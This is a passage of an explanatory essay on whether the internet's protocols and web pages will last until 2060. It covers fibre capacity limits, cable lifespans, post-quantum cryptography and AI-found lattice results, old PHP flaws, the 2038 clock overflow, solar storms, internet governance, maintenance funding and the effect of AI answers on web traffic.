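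Some of the internet's older conventions are built into its chips. Fast switches read certain information from a fixed position in each packet. IPv6 allows optional extra headers that move this information further along, and Huston says that operators find it easier to drop such packets than to build chips that can follow the headers at full speed. QUIC also takes more work to process. TechnologyChecker cites a 2024 conference paper in which it was up to 45% slower than HTTP/2 on connections above 500 megabits a second. Better chips would help with both problems, so a plateau in chip performance would favour the older protocols.

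Overall, a plateau would probably make the protocols slightly more stable. It can't make a large difference, because they were already likely to last.

### How much a fibre can carry

Cegłowski thought the internet's connections would hold it back. On Idle Words, he described the near future as one of "power constrained devices in a bandwidth-constrained environment", and said that the ability to move information doesn't grow exponentially. Huston holds almost the opposite view, that transmission is becoming an abundant commodity.

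For long-distance cables, Cegłowski was wrong about the past but may be right about the future. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the most data that a noisy channel can carry without errors. For an optical fibre, which can carry separate signals in two polarisations of light, it is roughly:

Bits per second = 2 × bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

The amplifiers in most undersea cables work over a bandwidth of about 5 terahertz. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 35 terabits a second. Doubling the signal power raises this by only 27%, to 44 terabits, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the power. Beyond a certain power, the light also distorts its own signal in the glass, so adding more reduces the capacity.

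For decades this limit hardly mattered, because fibres carried far less than it allowed. The equipment at each end improved as computer chips did, because it uses chips to correct the distortions a signal picks up on the way. The table shows four cables across the Atlantic. Each fibre pair has one fibre for each direction.

| Cable | In service | Fibre pairs | Terabits a second per pair | Total |
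|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-8 | 1988 | 2 | 0.00028 | 0.00056 |
| MAREA | 2018 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Dunant | 2021 | 12 | 21 | 250 |
| Anjana | about 2025 | 24 | 20 | 480 |

From TAT-8 to MAREA, capacity per fibre pair grew by about 45% a year. Since then it has hardly changed, like clock speed after 2004. Real cables carry less than the limit of 35 terabits per pair because no equipment reaches it exactly and operators leave a margin for ageing. On these assumptions, capacity per pair can grow by less than a factor of two, and better chips can't do much to change that.

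Cable builders responded by adding fibres, as chip designers had added cores. An undersea cable gets its electricity from the shore, so its amplifiers share a fixed supply. Splitting the signal power of one fibre between two lowers the signal-to-noise ratio in each from 10 to 5, but together they can carry 52 terabits a second, compared with 35 for the single fibre. Adding fibres works better than adding power, and programmers don't have to change anything to use them, as they did with extra cores.

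But doubling a fibre's speed often added little to its cost, whereas doubling the number of fibres added considerably more. According to PPC Land, internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025. At that rate, it would increase about 370-fold by 2060, and a route that one 24-pair cable can serve today would need nearly 9,000 pairs. At a few hundred million dollars per cable, 370 such cables would cost roughly $100 billion over 34 years. That is a lot for a single route, although nine cloud companies are spending more than nine times as much on capital investment in 2026 alone.

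The actual need should be smaller, because local copies of popular content keep most traffic from crossing oceans. On land, a single cable can hold thousands of fibres. New kinds of fibre may also raise the limit. For example, hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of glass, which greatly reduces the distortion and could allow a wider range of wavelengths. So the world probably won't run out of capacity, but the price of long-distance capacity may fall more slowly than it used to.

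### What has to be rebuilt before 2060

Engineers design undersea cables to last about 25 years, so every cable in use today will pass its design life by 2060, as will any that enters service before 2035. Some will last longer, but owners will have to replace most of them at least once.

Owners used to retire many cables early because newer ones were so much better. TAT-8, for example, was in service for only 14 years. Now that capacity per fibre has levelled off, owners have less reason to replace cables early and may well keep them in use for their full lifespan.

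Equipment on land wears out or becomes outdated faster. Companies typically replace servers and routers within about ten years. A new generation of mobile network has arrived roughly once a decade (3G in 2001, 4G in 2009 and 5G in 2019), and at that pace three or four more would arrive by 2060. Maintaining the internet therefore takes constant investment.

None of this rebuilding requires new protocols. IP works over almost anything that can carry bits, and it has already moved from telephone lines to fibre, mobile networks and satellites. It has lasted partly because engineers could replace everything beneath it without coordinating with the people who write software that runs on it.

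### Whether "internet time" has slowed

David Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, has described internet services as changing much faster than the foundations, though he later thought the pace had slowed. In 2019 he wrote in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Why Understanding the Digital Citizen Proves So Difficult* that a television or telephone from 1950 worked much like one from 2000, but the internet of 2019 bore "only a faint resemblance" to that of the 1990s. Researchers, he said, could barely understand one version before the next arrived.

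By 2024 Karpf was stressing that online change had slowed. He argued in *Bullet Points* that "Internet Time", the feeling that everything online changes every few months, had become far less frantic. In 1997 a nine-year-old computer was practically useless, but the laptop he bought in 2012 still worked in 2021, except for the "e" key. He dated the change to the early 2010s. In an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, he also said that the same few giant platforms had defined the internet for years, though this had begun to shift in 2022.

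These views are compatible, because services changed enormously between the 1990s and about 2010 and more slowly in the following decade. But Karpf's evidence for the slowdown is mostly about phones and laptops, and one slow decade is weak evidence about the next four. He also doubted that AI would change things soon, and progress since then has made that part of his argument out of date. Most of today's large websites would be familiar to someone from 2014, but asking a program to read them and write a reply might not be.

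The web's languages have lasted better than most services. In 2009 Jonny Axelson forecast that the web of 2022 would "not be dramatically different". Rendle (2022), in *The Web of 2042*, found that Axelson was right about the technology, since websites still used HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Keith (2023), in *Of Time And The Web*, points out that the first website is still online at its original address. Browsers have gained video, animation and flexible layouts since the first website without breaking old pages, largely because they skip HTML tags they don't recognise. Flash, which offered many of those features earlier, belonged to one company and disappeared once browsers could do the same things.

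Web pages don't last nearly as well as the languages they are written in. Cegłowski found that about 5% of the pages people had saved on his bookmarking site vanished each year. At that rate, about 9% of the pages saved in 2014 would still be there in 2060. One of his customers had lost 90% of what he saved in 1997, or nearly 13% a year.

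## What could break or replace today's internet by the 2060s

The internet's protocols and languages could survive until 2060 and the internet could still become a different place. Cegłowski made his forecast conditional on people not ruining it. On Idle Words he described the web he wanted to keep as one that nobody owned or controlled, and that anyone could use and add to without permission. For that internet to last, five conditions have to hold:

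1. Engineers repair its software and cryptography faster than attackers break them.
2. Its cables, data centres and power supplies survive, or their owners rebuild them.
3. Governments keep sharing one system of names, addresses and protocols.
4. Someone pays for maintenance.
5. People still use it themselves, instead of leaving that to software.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

When someone opens a web page, encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic, and authentication proves the server's identity. Both depend largely on RSA and elliptic curves, methods built on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. Its main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for authentication, use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

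Nobody has a quantum computer that can break RSA or elliptic curves, but the expected date has moved closer. Typical forecasts had been for 2035 or later. Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for full protection up to 2029 after Google found a much faster quantum method against elliptic curves and the company Oratomic estimated that 10,000 qubits might be enough. Spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later, so encryption has to change years before such a machine exists, while authentication only has to change before the machine is switched on.

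Encryption has changed quickly, by much the same route as QUIC. In early 2024, post-quantum methods protected nearly 2% of connections to Cloudflare that used the latest version of TLS. By June 2026, they protected over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network, according to *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* (Goldberg and Voci, 2026).

Authentication has only just begun to change, and its transition looks more like the slow move to IPv6, because browsers, servers and the organisations that issue certificates all have to upgrade together. The new signatures are also much bigger. One ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Operators try to keep DNS answers below about 1,232 bytes so that they fit in one packet, and a single ML-DSA signature would exceed that. Sites also aren't fully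 protected until they stop accepting the old methods, and doing so would lock out old devices.

US federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, and finish everything else by 2035, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Even if the rest of the world took twice as long, it would finish well before 2060.

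### The lattice results of November 2026

The new standards could themselves turn out to be weak. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that an AI model had found about lattices, including a quantum attack on the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack doesn't threaten the standards at present. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against their smallest versions. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which converts its whole mass into energy for computing, would take about 10²⁵⁰ seconds to do 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

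The result means that if cryptographers made each structured part of the lattice bigger, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than they had believed. The standards instead get their extra strength by using more parts of a fixed size. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether the improved attack will work against the standards. Other results in the same set strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but offer attackers less to exploit.

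The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to those standards. NIST had published a transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only in October, and it now promises a faster timetable.

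NIST's statement doesn't resolve a more worrying report from the day before, when American security officials said that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though they said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. He also collects guesses by well-informed people that the secret findings concern elliptic curves, but the government hasn't confirmed this. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports experts saying that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

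Past failures came with a lot of warning. Cryptographers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data hasn't been altered, in 2005, but nobody demonstrated it in practice until 2017, when the main browsers were already dropping SHA-1. AI could make future warnings much shorter. It is therefore important to build what NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without interrupting the systems that use it. CIRG also wants standards based on more varied mathematics, so that replacements are available. The internet will probably have to replace its cryptography at least once more before 2060, which few people will notice if it goes well.

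### Old flaws in PHP

A flaw in widely used software can do damage much sooner than a weakness in mathematics. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody knew how to exploit them. Then a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, showed that attackers could exploit them. The maintainers spent months quietly getting the fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them.

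The announcement still caused a scramble. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) reports that governments told website owners to install the fixes or take their sites offline. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes European governments doing so with their own servers. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

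Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking, but it didn't come. He credits the secrecy before the release and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It's hard to tell, because the precautions were part of the reason so little happened. Many servers stayed unpatched, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the maintainers had to fix seven more critical flaws in November, partly because one of the October fixes hadn't fully worked.

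AI may make the internet more dangerous over the next few years but safer in the 2050s. Attackers can use it to find flaws in old programs, but maintainers can too, and the number of those flaws is limited. The fixes only help where someone installs them, and many routers, cameras and abandoned websites have nobody to do that.

### The 2038 clock overflow

Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a signed 32-bit number. The largest such number is:

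2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds, or about 68 years

Some programs store time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, which reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later, an unrepaired program jumps back to December 1901. A device whose clock reads 1901 will treat every website's certificate as not yet valid, so it can't make secure connections.

Storing the time in 64 bits fixes the 2038 problem for 292 billion years. Nearly all new phones, PCs and servers already do this, and Linux has supported it on 32-bit machines since 2020. Cheap or long-lived devices, such as factory controllers and cars, are harder to fix when they run old software and never get updates. The similar problem in 2000 cost several hundred billion dollars to repair, by common estimates, and caused few serious failures. Some equipment will surely fail in 2038, perhaps including equipment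 that matters, but engineers know the date in advance, and 2060 is 22 years later.

### Cable cuts and cloud outages

Undersea cables suffer roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from anchors and fishing gear. There are about 600 cables. If the faults fell evenly and each repair took 40 days, a cable would be out of service for this share of the time:

200/600 × 40/365 = 3.7%

A country with one cable would then lose it for 13 days a year on average. If cables failed independently, a country with three would lose all of them at once for about 26 minutes a year.

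Recent breaks in undersea cables caused serious regional problems, which repair ships fixed. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and the repair took five weeks. West Africa had several cables, but in March 2024 a single event, probably an underwater landslide, broke four of them off Ivory Coast and disrupted the internet in around a dozen countries. In September 2025, cuts in the Red Sea slowed traffic between Asia and Europe, but companies sent most of it by other routes. A war would be worse, because an enemy could cut many cables and keep the repair ships away.

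Large cloud companies have become another common point of failure. The main outages of 2025 began with mistakes in software or settings:

| Date | Company | Cause | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | Faulty code in a system that checks requests | 7 hours |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon | Automation left a database service without an address in DNS | 15 hours |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft | Faulty configuration change | 8 hours |
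| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | A file grew larger than its software allowed | 6 hours |

In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain.

Fifteen hours is only 0.17% of a year, so even Amazon's outage left its service working more than 99.8% of the time. But more unrelated things fail together now than in 2014. The original internet could route around a broken network, but when a hosting company fails, the websites it hosts fail too, unless their owners pay for a second host.

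### Severe solar storms

In 1859 an eruption on the Sun caused the Carrington event, the most intense magnetic storm on record, which disabled telegraphs. A similar storm could induce strong currents in power lines and in the conductors that supply electricity to undersea cables. *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events* (Pete Riley, 2012) put the chance of such a storm in a given decade at about 12%. *Extreme Geomagnetic Storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) put it at about 10% or 3%, depending on the statistical curve used. *Probability Estimation of a Carrington-Like Geomagnetic Storm* (David Moriña and colleagues, 2019) put it at 0.5% to 1.9%.

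If the chance per decade is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one such storm in the 34 years to 2060 is 1 − (1 − p)^3.4:

| Estimate | Chance per decade | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | 12% | 35% |
| Riley and Love, heavier tail | 10% | 30% |
| Riley and Love, lighter tail | 3% | 10% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.5–1.9% | 2–6% |

The estimates differ so much because there are very few extreme solar storms to learn from, and nobody measured the 1859 storm well. Each estimate therefore depends on how quickly the researcher assumes storms become rarer as they get stronger.

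Researchers disagree about whether a severe solar storm could take down the internet. Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued in *Solar Superstorms* (2021) that it could, because long cables need powered amplifiers every 50 to 150 kilometres and nobody has tested them in such a storm. If many failed together, there wouldn't be enough ships to repair them. Google engineers replied in 2022 with voltage measurements from four ocean cables during smaller storms. The voltage changes rose in proportion to the magnetic disturbance, and extrapolating to a storm as large as the one in 1859 suggested that the cables would probably withstand it. The transatlantic cable TAT-8 also kept working during the March 1989 storm, which blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

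The Quebec blackout suggests that power loss is a greater danger. Magnetic storms don't affect fibre on land, but routers and data centres need electricity, and most have backup fuel for days at best. If a storm destroyed large transformers, some regions could be offline for months. That would be a disaster, but it wouldn't be a reason to redesign the internet.

### Who runs names, addresses and standards

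ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the top level of internet names, such as .com and .fr. The American government supervised this work until 2016. Five regional registries, including APNIC, hand out addresses. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), mostly paid by companies, write the main protocols. None of these bodies can force a network to comply. Networks follow their rules because a network that used its own names and addresses would have trouble reaching everyone else.

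This arrangement has passed some hard tests. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's .ru domain from the internet, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Africa's regional registry had no functioning board from 2022 until September 2025, while it fought lawsuits over addresses. African networks kept running because networks don't need a registry's permission to keep using addresses they already have. But the dispute shows that one determined litigant can paralyse an institution the internet relies on.

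Most national controls leave the internet's protocols unchanged. China blocks Google and Facebook and requires websites in the country to register, but its networks use the same IP, DNS and HTTP as everyone else's. Governments can censor the internet without replacing it, because a router can drop packets to one service and pass packets to another using the existing protocols. Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed a replacement for IP, called New IP, at a United Nations agency around 2019, but the agency did not adopt it. Governments also switch the internet off. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

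By 2060, people in different countries may see very different services over the same protocols. They largely did in 2014, so a wider difference would be little evidence against Cegłowski's forecast. A real split would require large countries to run rival name systems or give out the same addresses twice. Russia passed a law in 2019 to prepare for running its part of the internet separately, but it has stayed connected. Disconnecting would hurt its own businesses most, though a major war could lead it to do so anyway.

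### Who pays for maintenance

Much of the internet depends on software that is free to use. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles the security of PHP's core. Bergmann (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP*, reports that the PHP Foundation received $730,534 in 2025, while Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move its federal websites onto a PHP application, about 40 times as much per year. Most of the German money pays for moving the sites, and Bergmann doesn't claim that the comparison proves unfair treatment. But the comparison suggests that Germany could pay for a good deal of PHP's security by adding a little to what it already spends.

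Public bodies have similar trouble. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made progress in checking cryptographic products "in spite of the loss" of staff.

Maintaining the internet would take little money compared with what the industry spends. TeleGeography and Infra-Analytics estimated in 2025 that renewing and expanding the fleet that repairs undersea cables would cost about $3 billion by 2040, which is 0.3% of what nine cloud companies are spending on capital investment in 2026 alone. But everyone benefits from repairs whether or not they contribute, so each company would rather let someone else pay. Emergencies bring in funding for a while. For example, after a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL came to light in 2014, large companies began to fund the project, which had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. Maintenance will most likely stay underfunded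 and get money after each scare, which has been just about enough so far.

### Bots, AI answers and software agents

Bots already make more than a third of the web requests in Cloudflare's data. The security company Imperva put the automated share at 51% for 2024, but it measured only traffic to its own customers. Neither figure measures how many people are online. A person's browser may send dozens of requests to load one page with its pictures, while a bot often requests only the text, so bots probably account for a larger share of pages opened than of requests.

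The more important change is that people can get an answer without opening a page. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. About 18% of searches had a summary, so if the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced clicks on ordinary results by about 8% overall:

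0.18 × (15 − 8) / 15 = 8.4%

If every search showed a summary, the drop would be 47%. Part of the difference must have another cause, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and people with a simple question may never have clicked much.

Later figures still suggest a large effect. Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to news publishers in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat published by the Reuters Institute. A publisher that got half of its visits from search and earned the same from each visit would lose about 17% of its income. Wikipedia reported about 8% fewer human page views in 2025. It carries no advertising, but it finds its editors and donors among its readers.

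Publishers can respond by charging AI crawlers for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began letting sites do this with the code "402 Payment Required", which the designers of HTTP had reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone had used. Other publishers block crawlers or put their pages behind a login. Each response makes sense for the publisher, but together they make the web less open.

Software agents that shop, book and read on people's behalf need some new standards, such as ways to describe what a service can do and to prove whom an agent represents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol for connecting AI to tools and data in 2024, and Google introduced a protocol for communication between agents in 2025. Both can run over HTTP, so these new protocols, too, are being built on top of older ones.

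The condition most likely to fail is therefore that people use the web directly. If most people ask an assistant instead of visiting websites, the assistant's owner decides what they see, and fewer people have a reason to publish anything for strangers to find. The internet would still carry packets much like those of 2014, but the web would be very different from the one Cegłowski wanted to keep.

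### How much of the old web will be left

Even if the web stays open, most of its present pages will probably disappear. At Cegłowski's loss rate of 5% a year, about 9% of 2014's pages would remain in 2060 (0.95⁴⁶ = 0.094). Larger studies give similar rates. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone ten years later, or 4.7% a year. At that rate, 11% would survive 46 years. Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues found in 2021 that 72% of the links to specific pages in New York Times articles from 1998 no longer worked, a loss of nearly 6% a year.

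The forecast assumes that every page runs the same risk of disappearing. If half of all pages instead disappeared at 9% a year and the other half, perhaps those of libraries and governments, at 1%, the average loss would still start at 5%. After ten years, 65% of pages would remain, close to the 62% that Pew found and the 60% that a uniform 5% loss gives. But after 46 years, 32% would remain, compared with 9% at the uniform rate. Ten years of data are too few to tell which assumption is right, though Cegłowski did describe the loss in his own data as pretty steady.

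Archives save some of the web pages that disappear. The Internet Archive passed a trillion saved pages in October 2025. But it is a single non-profit, it has lost lawsuits over digitised books, and a hack took it offline for days in 2024.

### Which of these depend on hardware

Progress in hardware affects both the internet's security and how much people use websites directly. Quantum computers are the main reason to replace today's cryptography, so if they stalled, engineers would have more time to replace it. Faster ordinary chips matter much less. After a millionfold gain in computing, a 128-bit key would still be as hard to guess as a 108-bit key is now, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Cheaper computing would make it easier for AI to find security flaws, fix them, and answer questions that people once took to websites. A plateau in hardware, or limits on AI or chips, would slow those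 changes but wouldn't undo them, since today's AI models already do all three.

Physical survival, political agreement and funding depend very little on chips. Faster processors don't prevent damage from anchors or solar storms, keep governments on a shared name system, or lead companies to pay for software they can get for free. The loss of web pages also has little to do with hardware. A trillion pages of 100 kilobytes each would fit on disks costing about $3 million at $30 a terabyte. Pages disappear mainly because their owners close down, reorganise their sites or stop paying the bills, and cheaper storage won't give them a reason to keep the pages online.
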